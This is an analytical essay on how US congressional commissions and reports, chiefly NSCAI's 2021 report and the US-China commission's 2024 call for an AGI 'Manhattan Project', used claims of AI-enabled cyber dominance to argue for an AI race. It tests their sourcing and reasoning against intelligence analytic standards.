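# How US commissions and congressional reports have used AI cyber dominance to argue for an AI race

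## The bodies, the argument and a test for the evidence

Since 2021, advisory commissions created by the US Congress and some congressional committees have argued that the United States must lead the world in advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Cyber power is one of their reasons. They say the country with the best AI could break into foreign computer networks, crack codes and protect its own systems better than anyone else. This is a race rationale, an argument that a state must build a technology quickly because a rival will gain a dangerous advantage by getting it first.

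The best-known example is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commissioners took AGI to mean systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but added in the same sentence that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a much higher standard. A system that matched a competent person at everything would meet the first standard, the more usual meaning of AGI, but not the second. How much military use a state could get out of AGI depends a good deal on which standard a writer has in mind.

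Not every call for American leadership in AI rests on the cyber argument. Some writers make it outright, some only hint at it, and others want the lead for economic reasons or for ordinary military strength. To tell them apart, a reader has to follow the evidence trail from a recommendation back through the text and notes to its source, such as testimony or data. The sources a reader can reach this way depend on the kind of body that wrote the document.

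### Who writes these documents

Congress creates advisory commissions by law to study a subject and advise lawmakers on it. *Congressional Commissions* (2026), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, uses a narrower definition. It counts only commissions that are also temporary and have at least some members appointed by members of Congress. By that definition, Congress has created more than 170 since 1989. The members are usually former officials and subject experts. They hold hearings, do research, and finish with a report that contains findings (what the commission holds to be true) and recommendations (what it wants Congress to do).

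A commission of this kind cannot carry out its own recommendations, and lawmakers who disagree "may simply ignore them", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2025). The report adds that commissioners can have agendas and biases like anyone else. Commissions do have standing, however. Congress usually divides the appointments between the two parties because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Designing Congressional Commissions*, a bipartisan membership can make the findings more credible to Congress and the public.

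The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission does not appear in the Congressional Research Service's 2025 list of 172 commissions, probably because the law gives it no end date. (The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, does appear.) Congress created the U.S.-China commission in October 2000, while it was opening up trade with China, to monitor the consequences for national security. Under the commission's *Charter*, the section of US law that governs it, party leaders in the two chambers choose its 12 members, three for each party in each chamber. Members serve renewable terms of about two years and have one vote each. By 1 December every year they must send Congress a report, in a public and a classified version, on a fixed list of eleven topics. The list includes China's cyber capabilities and operations but not AI, so the commission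 has to cover AI under other topics, such as cyber operations, military modernisation or technology transfer.

The commissioners can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and ask the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and other agencies for information. The charter does not give them subpoena power, so they depend on willing witnesses. For the 2024 report they held six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses, received open and classified briefings, and travelled to Taiwan, Japan and three US military commands. They put what they learned in the briefings into the public text or, where necessary, a classified annex.

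A hearing record contains several kinds of material, and a note that cites one may refer to any of them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's first hearing of 2024, held on 1 February, was published as *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). It had nine witnesses on three panels, one of which covered China's military use of AI and quantum technology and had three researchers from the think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security. The transcript includes the witnesses' prepared papers, their spoken answers, some later written replies and the commissioners' opening remarks. Before any witness had spoken, Jacob Helberg, who co-chaired, described AI as "a factory for intelligence" that could, among other things, find a cyber exploit, meaning a way to use a software flaw to break into a system. He wanted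 "technology dominance" rather than parity, mostly on economic grounds, because China, with four times the population, could have four times the output if it matched American productivity. Such remarks show what a commissioner already believed, and are much weaker evidence than a researcher's paper with its own sources.

All 12 members voted for the 2024 report, and Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, said that they had also voted on which ten of the 32 recommendations mattered most. The unanimous vote shows that people chosen by both parties could accept the report, but it is weak evidence that each of them had examined any particular argument in such a long document. The staff also act as a check. In an interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, published as *The China Commission's Report*, the commissioner Leland Miller said that staff commonly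 tell commissioners when the evidence doesn't support a point, and then do more research. His colleague Mike Kuiken, who had spent years reading intelligence in the Senate, was impressed by how much the staff found in open sources. Both men have an interest in the commission's reputation, and the check they describe is a working habit that the charter does not enforce.

Congressional committees differ from commissions because their members are elected lawmakers. Standing committees are permanent and can write bills and send them to the full chamber. A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular subject. The House has had one on competition with China since 2023. Under the U.S. Congress resolution text, it could investigate and recommend policy but had no authority to act on any bill. Its recommendations are therefore formally nonbinding, much like a commission's, though its members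 can vote for them on the House floor.

Committees get most of their public information from hearings. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) lists four types: legislative, oversight, investigative and confirmation. Members use all four to gather information, and a committee doesn't have to write a law based on what it hears. Witnesses at investigative hearings are the most likely to appear under subpoena and under oath. At the other types, the chair has wide freedom to decide who speaks and in what order. Staff often interview prospective witnesses before the committee invites them, and committees consider which viewpoints they want represented, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). So when three witnesses agree that AI will decide the next war, their agreement may reflect the state of expert opinion or the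 committee's choice of witnesses.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has some safeguards for testimony in its *Rules of the Select Committee* for 2025 and 2026. The minority party can call at least one witness. Every witness takes an oath, and those from outside government should disclose recent federal contracts, foreign payments, and any post as director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. Each has five minutes to speak and files a longer written statement. The oath discourages lying, which helps when testimony is about what a company sold to whom, but it does little to make a five-year forecast of AI capabilities more reliable, because a witness can sincerely believe a wrong forecast.

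A report of the select committee needs a majority vote at a meeting, with the names of those for and against recorded, and any member who gives notice has at least two business days to file a dissent. The rules set no such procedure for staff reports. Aides write these under the direction of the chair or, on the minority side, the party's senior member, usually without a committee vote. Staff reports can still be better documented than committee reports, since the aides who write them have often collected the records themselves. The U.S.-China commission also publishes staff papers and research by outside contractors alongside its annual report, and a commissioner's vote on the annual report does not cover them.

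### The argument in five premises

Two terms carry most of the weight. AI-enabled cyber dominance is a lasting superiority in attacking, defending or spying on computer networks that one state gains from better AI. A disarming cyber first strike is a cyberattack that disables a rival's military, including its means of retaliation, before it can respond. An argument that runs all the way from AI to a national race needs five premises:

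1. AI will greatly strengthen cyber operations.
2. The leader in AI will hold that advantage long enough to use it.
3. The leader can turn the advantage into strategic superiority, at the extreme into a disarming first strike.
4. A rival is pursuing the same thing.
5. A national crash programme is the best response.

The premise about capability is the easiest to check, because people can test AI systems against real or simulated networks. Even strong test results do not show who benefits.

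The premise about a lasting lead depends on whether the lead would last longer than an attack takes to prepare. If a rival is six months behind and a serious campaign against its networks takes two years to prepare, the lead will be gone before anyone can use it. A lead can shrink when spies steal a model or when developers publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It can also shrink when defenders repair the flaws they find, or when an attacker reveals a secret way in by using it. But a leader whose AI speeds up its own research might pull further ahead. A writer who relies on this premise should give some reason for expecting one outcome over the other.

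Turning an advantage into strategic superiority can mean anything from better espionage to a disarming strike. Reading a rival's messages for years is a large gain, but it does not disarm the rival. A disarming strike is far more demanding because the attacker has to reach every means of retaliation at about the same moment, including submarines at sea and command systems with no connection to the public internet. The attacker also has to be confident beforehand that the attack will work, since a mistake could mean nuclear war. Phrases like "decisive advantage" let a writer raise fears of a disarming strike while offering evidence only for better espionage.

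It also matters whether evidence about a rival government shows that it wants to lead the world in AI, that it has a programme aimed at AGI, or that it intends to use AGI for cyber dominance. Public plans and speeches often establish the first, an ambition many governments share. The other two need separate evidence, such as budgets, military writings or intelligence.

The last premise, that a crash programme is the best response, is a judgement about policy. It requires comparing a crash programme with other responses, such as hardening American networks, protecting AI laboratories from theft, restricting exports of advanced chips, and seeking an agreement with the rival. A crash programme can also change the facts used to justify it, because a rival without one may start its own when it learns that the United States has one.

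Two weaker claims often appear in the same paragraphs as this argument. They are much easier to support, but even together they don't make the case for a race. One is that AI helps attackers in general. This bears only on the capability premise, and it could be true even if criminals, small states and large ones all gained at once and nobody dominated. Helberg's remark about finding a cyber exploit is a claim of this kind. The other is that defenders need AI to keep up. This is a good reason to spend money on defence whether or not a race exists. If anything, it counts against the idea of strategic superiority, because each improvement in defence leaves the leading attacker with less to exploit.

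### Five questions

The same five questions apply to every commission report and hearing, whatever its conclusion:

1. What does the body claim?
2. On what source does the claim rest?
3. What proof does the body offer of the rival's intent?
4. How much uncertainty does it state?
5. Does the recommendation follow?

These are close to the rules that US intelligence analysts already work under. The rules have a history. The National Intelligence University traces them to the attacks of September 2001 and to the flawed intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons programmes, which contained statements of confidence without explanation. In 2004 Congress passed a law that required evaluators to check whether intelligence products express uncertainty properly. Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. The version in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic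 Standards* (2015) has five general standards, the last of which breaks down into nine rules of tradecraft. Several of them match the five questions closely:

| Question | Nearest rule for intelligence analysts |
|---|---|
| What does the body claim? | Separate the underlying information from assumptions and judgements, and state an assumption openly when the argument hangs on it |
| On what source? | Identify the sources and describe their quality, including access, motive and possible bias |
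| What proof of the rival's intent? | No separate rule; the nearest is the duty to weigh plausible alternative explanations |
| How much uncertainty? | Use fixed terms for likelihood and explain the basis for them |
| Does the recommendation follow? | No equivalent for policy advice; judgements need coherent reasoning and relevant information behind them |

The rule on likelihood is the most precise. Analysts choose from seven bands, in which "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certain" 95 to 99 per cent. They state their confidence, which concerns how good the evidence is, separately from likelihood, and may not put the two in the same sentence. A companion directive, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered note whenever a judgement depends on a source.

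The bands help in assessing the five premises together. Suppose an analyst rated each of the four factual premises at 80 per cent, the top of "likely", assuming each time that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, which is in the band for "unlikely". A supporter of the race could fairly answer that a 41 per cent chance of a rival gaining such power is reason enough to act, as people insure against much smaller risks. That may well be right, but this argument from risk works only if the writer states the odds alongside the cost of the programme and the risks it creates.

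Directive 203 covers the intelligence agencies and any other part of government that the president or the Director of National Intelligence brings under it, but not commissions or committees of Congress. The U.S.-China commission's charter calls for "a full analysis, along with conclusions and recommendations", but sets no standard for sources or for stating uncertainty. The Federal Advisory Committee Act also applies to the commission, but it deals with matters like open meetings and sets no standard for evidence. Congress has in effect put a duty on intelligence analysts that it has not put on its own China commission. The House select committee's rules cover notice, oaths, disclosure and dissent, and leave the quality of evidence to the members.

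Some of that difference is reasonable. Analysts must not shape their work to favour a policy, but the law requires the commission to recommend one, so it would be unfair to mark it down for having an opinion. The demands about sources and uncertainty carry over much better, because lawmakers need to know how well supported a claim is, whoever makes it. The commissioners also hold security clearances and can put material in a classified annex. If a public report gives no source for a claim, it is fair to call the claim unproved in public, but the members may have seen more evidence.

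### The questions at work

Here is a sentence invented for the purpose, of a type that could appear in a commission's report:

> The first nation to reach AGI will be able to disable its rivals' armed forces, and China is determined to be first, so Congress should fund a crash programme now.

The writer never uses the word "cyber", but switching off armed forces is a disarming first strike, the most extreme form of the premise about strategic superiority. The premises about capability and a lasting lead are only implied, so readers can't tell how long the first nation would stay ahead.

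Suppose a note cites a witness's written statement that AI tools had sharply cut the time needed to find flaws in software. This may be a very good source for the premise that AI strengthens cyber operations, but it doesn't support the claim that AI could disable armies. Suppose the note on China's determination cites a government plan to become the world leader in the AI industry. The plan shows ambition, but it doesn't mention AGI or any wish to use AI against foreign militaries. The writer has inferred these without saying so.

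The phrase "will be able to" gives no odds or conditions, so there is no treatment of uncertainty to assess. An intelligence analyst who meant it would have to write "almost certain" and defend a figure of at least 95 per cent, which the witness's statement comes nowhere near supporting. The recommendation would not follow even if everything before it were true, because the writer has not compared the crash programme with any alternative. If such a first strike were possible, cutting the links between military networks and anything an attacker could reach might be cheaper and quicker.

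A careful commissioner could defend a narrower version of the sentence, claiming that one witness had found AI much faster at discovering software flaws, and that Chinese plans aim to lead the AI industry, with no public sign of a programme to disable foreign forces. The commissioner could add that a disarming strike is very unlikely in the next few years but would be grave enough to prepare for. These claims would support funding to harden military networks and gather intelligence on Chinese AI programmes. Justifying a crash programme to build AGI would require different evidence, above all about how long a lead would last.

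## The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018 to 2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) produced the earliest of the major reports. Congress created it through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018, and asked it how to advance AI to meet the country's security and defence needs. The act also listed topics for the commission, which according to NSCAI's *Preface* included ethics, the risks of military use and "the means to sustain technological advantage". So Congress had already decided that the United States should keep a lead in AI, and it asked the commissioners how to do so.

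Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the 15 commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the chair, and Robert Work, deputy secretary of defence from 2014 to 2017, was the vice chair. They started in the spring of 2019, and Congress put some of their recommendations into law before the final report appeared. NSCAI held five public sessions, about 15 hours in all, and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. It submitted the final report on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to the press release in Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

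### What the commissioners asked for

Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens NSCAI's *Final Report*, that America is "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The report's main sums and deadlines appear in that letter, the executive summary and the chapter on war, *AI and Warfare*.

| Request | Sum or deadline |
|---|---|
| Defence Department to set readiness goals for AI and design a joint warfighting network | End of 2021 |
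| Defence Department and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" | 2025 |
| Non-defence research on AI | Double every year, to $32 billion a year by 2026 |
| Expansion of federal AI research and development | $40 billion |
| Chip manufacturing in the United States | Perhaps $35 billion, to stay at least two generations ahead of China |

Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion "a modest down payment" and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. They compared it with the interstate highways, for which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956, or about $96 billion in 2021 dollars. The commissioners also wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the vice president, and a new academy to train technologists for government.

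These large requests are spread over research, chips, schools, visas and military purchasing, with no single programme to build a single system. The commissioners wrote in the executive summary that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon", and that AI is not one breakthrough like a stealth bomber. The US-China commission's 2024 call for a crash programme differs because it assumes a goal that one country can reach first.

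The reasons for the spending were just as varied, and cyber attacks were one of them. NSCAI warned that within a decade China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI and American forces could lose their technical edge. Schmidt and Work worried that one plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made most of the world's most advanced chips. They also described the competition as one between democratic and authoritarian uses of AI.

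### The cyber passages and their sources

The first chapter, *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, covers hacking most fully. It lists five threats: AI-generated propaganda, the harvesting of personal data, accelerated cyber attacks, attacks on AI systems themselves, and biotechnology. The commissioners conceded at the start that adversaries don't need AI to hack American networks or steal data on a large scale, but argued that AI had begun to change such attacks "in kind and in degree".

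The commission said malware would be able to turn into thousands of different forms once inside a computer, making it hard to catch with software that looks for known code. It said tools that use deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, could already find weak points, conceal malware and attack selectively. Attackers could use machine learning in every phase of a campaign. Old infrastructure and medical devices still had unrepaired flaws, and new flaws were multiplying in 5G networks, internet-connected devices and software supply chains.

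The commissioners wrote that malware which changes its form already made up more than 90 per cent of malicious programs. Their notes cite a 2018 report by Webroot, which sells security software. Criminals were writing such malware in the 1990s, long before machine learning was any use to them. The figure reflects the malware defenders faced in 2018, but it is not evidence that AI had made the problem worse.

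The sentence about reinforcement learning has three sources. The first is a review of research on fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed inputs until it breaks. The second is DeepExploit, a hacking tool published on the code-sharing site GitHub. The third is DeepLocker, a demonstration by IBM researchers of malware that stays hidden until it recognises its target. These show what was technically possible, but none of them documents a state using AI in an attack. The commissioners' sentence is also slightly imprecise, because DeepLocker uses a neural network to recognise its target, not reinforcement learning.

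The commissioners had better support for their central judgement, that adversaries had "a clear path" to far more effective attacks and espionage. They cited the proceedings of a 2019 workshop at the National Academies, an academic survey, and two studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Jason Matheny, the centre's founding director, sat on the commission, which is a reason to want other sources as well. But the centre was hardly alarmist, since one of the two studies is subtitled *Hype and Reality*. The commissioners cited only the workshop for the boldest claim in the passage, that machine learning "will change the nature of cyber warfare and cyber crime". Workshop proceedings record what participants said and are not a joint finding of the Academies, so the certainty of "will" is the commissioners' own.

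The commissioners cited the SolarWinds breach of 2020, in which hackers entered federal agencies through a supplier's software updates, as an example of weak software supply chains. The example is fair, but the breach was a skilled attack that needed no AI. The notes to the cyber passage cite no intelligence on Chinese or Russian work on AI for hacking, though the commissioners may have seen some, since NSCAI kept classified material out of its public releases.

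NSCAI's proposed remedies were defensive. It wanted security agencies to install sensors on their networks and use the data to train AI that would detect and respond to intrusions. It asked for realistic, large-scale tests of these systems, including tests against attackers who try to fool them. The systems would share warnings at machine speed, flag unusual behaviour and limit the damage from malware across government networks. NSCAI also proposed a joint cyber centre, modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center, to pool intelligence and coordinate responses. The idea for the centre came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which had reported to Congress on cyber defence in March 2020.

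The commissioners also warned that AI "can't defend inherently vulnerable digital infrastructure", and said Congress should keep carrying out the Solarium Commission's recommendations on ordinary security as a foundation. AI systems needed securing too. In a survey the commissioners cited, only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The commissioners wanted dedicated teams of government testers to try to break AI systems before adversaries did.

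All of this follows reasonably well from the evidence. If attackers are getting faster, it makes sense to repair old systems and automate detection, and neither step requires knowing exactly how good Chinese hackers will become.

### How far the argument went

NSCAI wrote that AI would change how states fight in every domain, including cyberspace, but that war would "not hinge on a single new weapon, technology, or operational concept". It expected advantage to come from the combination of a military's data, algorithms, networks, weapons and ways of fighting. The commissioners did not claim in the threat chapter, the warfare chapter or the executive summary that AI could give one state decisive cyber superiority.

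The threat chapter comes closest to nuclear strategy in a footnote, where the commissioners compared AI-enhanced attacks on the economy, infrastructure and social cohesion to counter-value targeting, the Cold War term for strikes on a rival's cities and economy rather than its weapons. So the catastrophe they had in mind was damage to American society, and they did not suggest that it would leave the country unable to retaliate.

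The commissioners plainly asserted one of the five premises in the argument from AI to a national race, that AI would strengthen cyber operations. They gave less support for the premise that a lead would last. In the conclusion of the executive summary, they wrote that "advances in AI build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", but they cited no source and were referring to AI in general. Other passages weigh against a lasting lead. Schmidt and Work described AI as "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly", and expected criminals and terrorists as well as states to use it in cyber attacks. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), published in January, stated more bluntly that many security uses of AI would need only modest resources and "good, but not great, expertise".

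The two positions can be reconciled. Schmidt and Work also thought that only a few large companies and powerful states might be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs, so the frontier could stay concentrated while older tools spread. The leader's advantage would then depend on whether its newest tools were so much better that rivals with last year's tools couldn't cope. The commissioners did not address that question for cyber operations, and they left out the premise that a leader could turn its advantage in hacking into strategic superiority.

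The commission had good evidence of China's ambition. The draft cites China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and military writings about using AI to leapfrog American conventional strength. One source was the researcher Elsa Kania's 2019 testimony to the US-China commission. The military examples are drone swarms, reconnaissance, electronic countermeasures and coordinated strikes. They show that China wanted a more capable military, but not that it had a plan for AI-enabled cyber dominance.

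The commissioners did not expect AGI soon, so they did not argue for a crash programme to build it. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* treated more general AI as one of several research frontiers and gave no date for it. It described existing systems as having "narrow and deep competencies" that differed fundamentally from human abilities, and said that even the best lacked common sense.

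The commissioners were fairly open about uncertainty, but they didn't give probabilities. They wrote, "Forecasting the future of AI is difficult", and noted that few people five years earlier had foreseen systems that could write almost like a person. They also admitted that it was uncertain which methods of cyber attack would dominate. In the executive summary they acknowledged that AI-enabled attacks had so far been limited, then called them "the tip of the iceberg" without stating a basis for that forecast. Schmidt and Work addressed the general problem of uncertainty by quoting Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who had observed that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least.

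Kissinger's point is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants to wait for proof, but it supports almost any policy equally well, including heavy defence spending or an early agreement with China. It therefore can't show that a particular amount of spending is right. The commissioners did look beyond competition. They called for talks with rivals on how AI affects stability in a crisis, and for Russia and China to commit to letting only humans authorise the use of nuclear weapons, though they rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons.

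### The commissioners' companies

Several commissioners worked for companies that sold cloud computing and stood to gain from the commission's advice. Besides Schmidt, VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* named Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business and was about to lead the company; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist; and Andrew Moore, the head of AI at Google Cloud. The commission wanted the government to build a national research infrastructure that included cloud computing, adopt AI across the Defence Department and buy more from private firms.

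The commission did recognise the problem. Moore and Horvitz abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. A cloud company's interest is most obvious in those chapters, which cover the groundwork for using AI throughout the Defence Department and the new federal money for research. VentureBeat reported no abstention by Catz or Jassy, whose companies had much the same interest.

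Schmidt told the final meeting that the report distilled the views of "hundreds and hundreds of experts". In their letter, he and Work presented business experience as a qualification, writing that the executives were the most frustrated by slow progress in government because they knew that large institutions could adopt AI. Neither remark fully answers the objection, because experts whom a commission consults can share its outlook, and people who know a product well can still have a reason to oversell it.

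Some of the advice went against the big companies' interests. The commissioners argued that consolidation in the AI industry was hurting American competitiveness, and they wanted the research infrastructure to give people outside the largest firms access to computing power, though the machines might still have been Amazon's or Microsoft's. The conflict of interest seems most serious for the advice on how much to spend and on what. It matters less for the claim that AI helps hackers, because the sources for that claim are public and mostly come from people who were not on the commission.

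### The successor, and what had changed by 2025

NSCAI closed in the autumn of 2021. Schmidt then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private nonprofit that took up much of the commission's agenda. The commission's former executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became its head. Unlike NSCAI, SCSP has no mandate from Congress and does not have to follow federal advisory committee rules or answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

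In January 2025 SCSP published *Welcome to the Arena*, a "gaps analysis" that compares the United States with China in twelve technologies. SCSP wrote it for the incoming Trump administration, and also as a sample of what the White House technology council would produce. NSCAI had proposed the council four years earlier, but it still did not exist.

The section on AI, SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), rates the race as "contested", with moderate confidence. Private investment in American AI was almost nine times China's in 2023, but China had the most developers of large language models, and its best open models matched closed American ones. This assessment is more worrying than the commissioners' in 2021, when they feared that China might take the lead within ten years. The analysts' key findings are not entirely consistent with the rating, though, because they list AI among the fields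 where the United States "maintains leadership", with China narrowing the gap.

The larger change concerned AGI. In 2021 the commission treated general AI as a research frontier and gave no date for it. By January 2025 SCSP wrote that AGI "could arrive as soon as 2025-2027". Its only source for the date is a 2024 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, on a podcast run by the managers of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Amodei had an informed view because he could see unreleased models, but he also led a company that raised money on the promise of such systems. An intelligence analyst would have had to describe both his access and his motive. SCSP described neither and cited no second forecast. Its "moderate" confidence applies to its rating of the race, not to the date, and "could arrive as soon as" is compatible with almost any probability.

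Despite the shorter timetable, the section on AI makes no cyber argument. The analysts expected AGI to disrupt "entire economic sectors" and described it as an inflection point, but did not mention hacking or military superiority. Cybersecurity appears elsewhere in the gaps analysis, in a count of published lists of priority technologies. It was on only 11 of 40 American lists in 2022 and had since become a top-five priority for both government and other organisations. SCSP presented the count only as a measure of interest among the people who write such lists.

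A month later, David Lin, who led SCSP's work on future technology, presented the group's findings to the US-China commission. He testified on 6 February 2025 at a hearing about Made in China 2025, Beijing's ten-year industrial plan. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released its R1 model, and Lin (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, told the commissioners that it had shown a cheaper route to strong performance and a possible path to AGI.

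Lin gave more specific evidence of Chinese interest in AGI than NSCAI had. He said China had "at least two national programs with the open ambition to achieve AGI", the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He cited the two institutes' own websites, which are good evidence of their stated goals but much weaker evidence of their funding or political backing. He added that DeepSeek, which also named AGI as a goal, had no direct government connection, which complicates the picture of a state-run race. He quoted one passage of the 2017 plan inconsistently, first as a target for 2025 and then, a page later, as a target for 2030.

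Lin said that if China won, an authoritarian state would control the world's digital infrastructure, dominate its technology platforms and command the production of critical technologies. It could use them to transform its economy and military, perhaps keeping the advantage "for generations to come". This claim of a lasting lead is stronger than NSCAI's remark about first movers, but the lead is in inventing and adopting technology of every kind. Lin discussed cyber attacks only as a danger to the United States, warning that anything with an internet connection is open to hacking and that security failures left critical systems exposed.

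His advice also stayed close to the 2021 report. He again called for the White House technology council, along with money for AI-powered research tools such as automated laboratories, new energy infrastructure, regional innovation zones and better protection for American research. He did not ask for a crash programme to build AGI, although the body he was addressing had made one its top recommendation a few months earlier.

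Lin brought the commissioners a list of questions for deciding which technologies deserve a national effort. The questions include whether a technology could "change the military balance of power outright by its existence", whether the first country to develop it could lock in its position, whether private industry would develop it without government help, and how rivals would react to an American push. An advocate of a national programme for AGI would need to answer all of them. Lin offered the list as a tool for policymakers and did not apply it to AI.

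## How the 2024 recommendation was defended, attacked and taken up

The U.S.-China commission published its call for an AGI programme on 19 November 2024, and the first serious criticism appeared the same day. Over the next year commissioners defended the idea in interviews. Jacob Helberg, Mike Kuiken and Randall Schriver did most of the defending, and none of them gave cyber superiority as a reason.

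### The commissioners' reasons

Helberg told Reuters that countries "first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" could often shift the global balance of power, and that "China is racing towards AGI". Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategy. As an example of how the government could help, Helberg suggested faster permits for data centres, because energy was a bottleneck in training large models.

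Kuiken and Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, spoke to Axios about the recommendation in February 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. Kuiken thought that everyone was heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover". He didn't explain what the first mover would gain, in cyber operations or anything else. He expected the project to work through contracts with AI companies, as he said the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had. The commissioners had left the details to the executive branch.

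The comparison is only partly right. Companies such as DuPont did build and run plants for the Manhattan Project, but the Army directed the work and the government owned the bombs. A contract with an AI company could leave the company in control of the system, and a state can get cyber dominance only from a system it can use. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, seems to treat the commission's proposal as closer to the wartime model, describing it as "a centralized, state-led effort" that coordinates private companies.

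Axios also asked whether the commissioners had considered that humans might lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He accepted that there were risks and said the country would have to confront them along the way. Kuiken addressed who should own such a system, but the question was whether any owner could control it. If loss of control is a real possibility, hurrying probably makes it more likely, and that is a danger to weigh against the benefits of a crash programme.

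Kuiken's most important answer was about evidence. When he proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, he told them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. This makes some sense, since DeepSeek had just surprised many people. But the argument then no longer depends on China's intent, because someone who expects no warning can't be reassured by the absence of one. The same assumption would justify crash programmes in quantum computing, biotechnology and any other field where China might be ahead. Kuiken's claim was also weaker than Helberg's, because he asked people to assume that China might be further along than it looked, while Helberg stated as fact that China was racing.

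Schriver said he would worry more if the United States were "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead. He thought DeepSeek's release was well timed because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. Those controls are a different policy from a crash programme and do not depend on anyone building AGI.

In a later interview with ChinaTalk, Kuiken said that Helberg and Cliff Sims, another commissioner, had worked with him on the recommendation, and that they had been "way ahead of the curve". The host, Jordan Schneider, replied that government action had proved unnecessary because "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism" had done the job. His objection is serious, and David Lin's list of questions included whether private industry would develop a technology anyway.

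Leland Miller, who joined Kuiken in that interview, came closest to a cyber argument. His nightmare was that China would be first to break quantum cryptography, achieve AGI or make some other enormous breakthrough in AI. His next example was a Chinese cure for cancer. Codebreaking is a cyber capability, but Miller listed it separately from AGI and later linked cryptography to quantum computing. He worried about the shock of falling behind and the control China would have over whatever it invented.

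In public, the commissioners relied on the general advantage of being first and on the fear that China would get there first. They may also have had cyber reasons that were not published, because Reuters used only short quotations and Axios edited its interview for length. Helberg, at least, knew the cyber argument, since he had mentioned cyber exploits at the commission's hearing in February 2024.

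### Helberg's post at Palantir

Reuters identified Helberg as a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the US armed forces and intelligence agencies. It did not discuss this role further, and the main critic of the recommendation did not mention it.

Palantir and other companies in the industry could expect to gain from more federal spending on AI. Reuters noted that OpenAI had called for more government funding a week earlier. Two of NSCAI's commissioners from cloud companies had abstained on the chapters closest to their employers' business, but Helberg voted for the 2024 report.

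Still, Helberg's job doesn't explain the recommendation very well. Kuiken, a former aide to the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer, says he proposed it, and the vote was unanimous. Helberg's statement about China would need a source in any case, and his conflict of interest is another good reason to want one.

### Garrison Lovely's criticism

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist writing a book about the race to build superintelligence, made the main criticism in his newsletter, where he called the commission's evidence "threadbare". He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report of almost 800 pages, all in the passages that recommended building it, and nothing that supported what Helberg had told Reuters. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

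He argued only that any solid evidence the commissioners had should have been in the report, and did not claim to know that China wasn't racing. The commissioners could answer that they had seen classified material or, like Kuiken, that waiting for proof is a mistake. Either answer would give Congress a reason to ask more questions but would not strengthen the published case.

Lovely then looked at China's own statements. The 2017 plan sets a target of one trillion yuan for the size of the AI industry in 2030, which he put at about $190 billion in today's money. He cited a commercial forecast that the Chinese market would reach $155 billion by then anyway. He saw this as normal industrial growth, with no sign of a technology that would overturn the balance of power. His comparison is a bit unfair because it omits the plan's target for related industries, which is ten times larger, but a bigger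 sales target wouldn't be evidence of an AGI programme either.

One reader, who welcomed the criticism, objected that almost nothing can be learned from a public document from 2017 about what Chinese leaders privately want now, since nearly everyone has changed their mind about AI since then. Lovely conceded that the plan was not the best guide, but thought it more telling that a commission devoted to China had found nothing better. That is a fair inference about the public evidence but a weaker one about China, because the commissioners may not have looked very hard, and Kuiken's advice to assume the worst would have given them little reason to.

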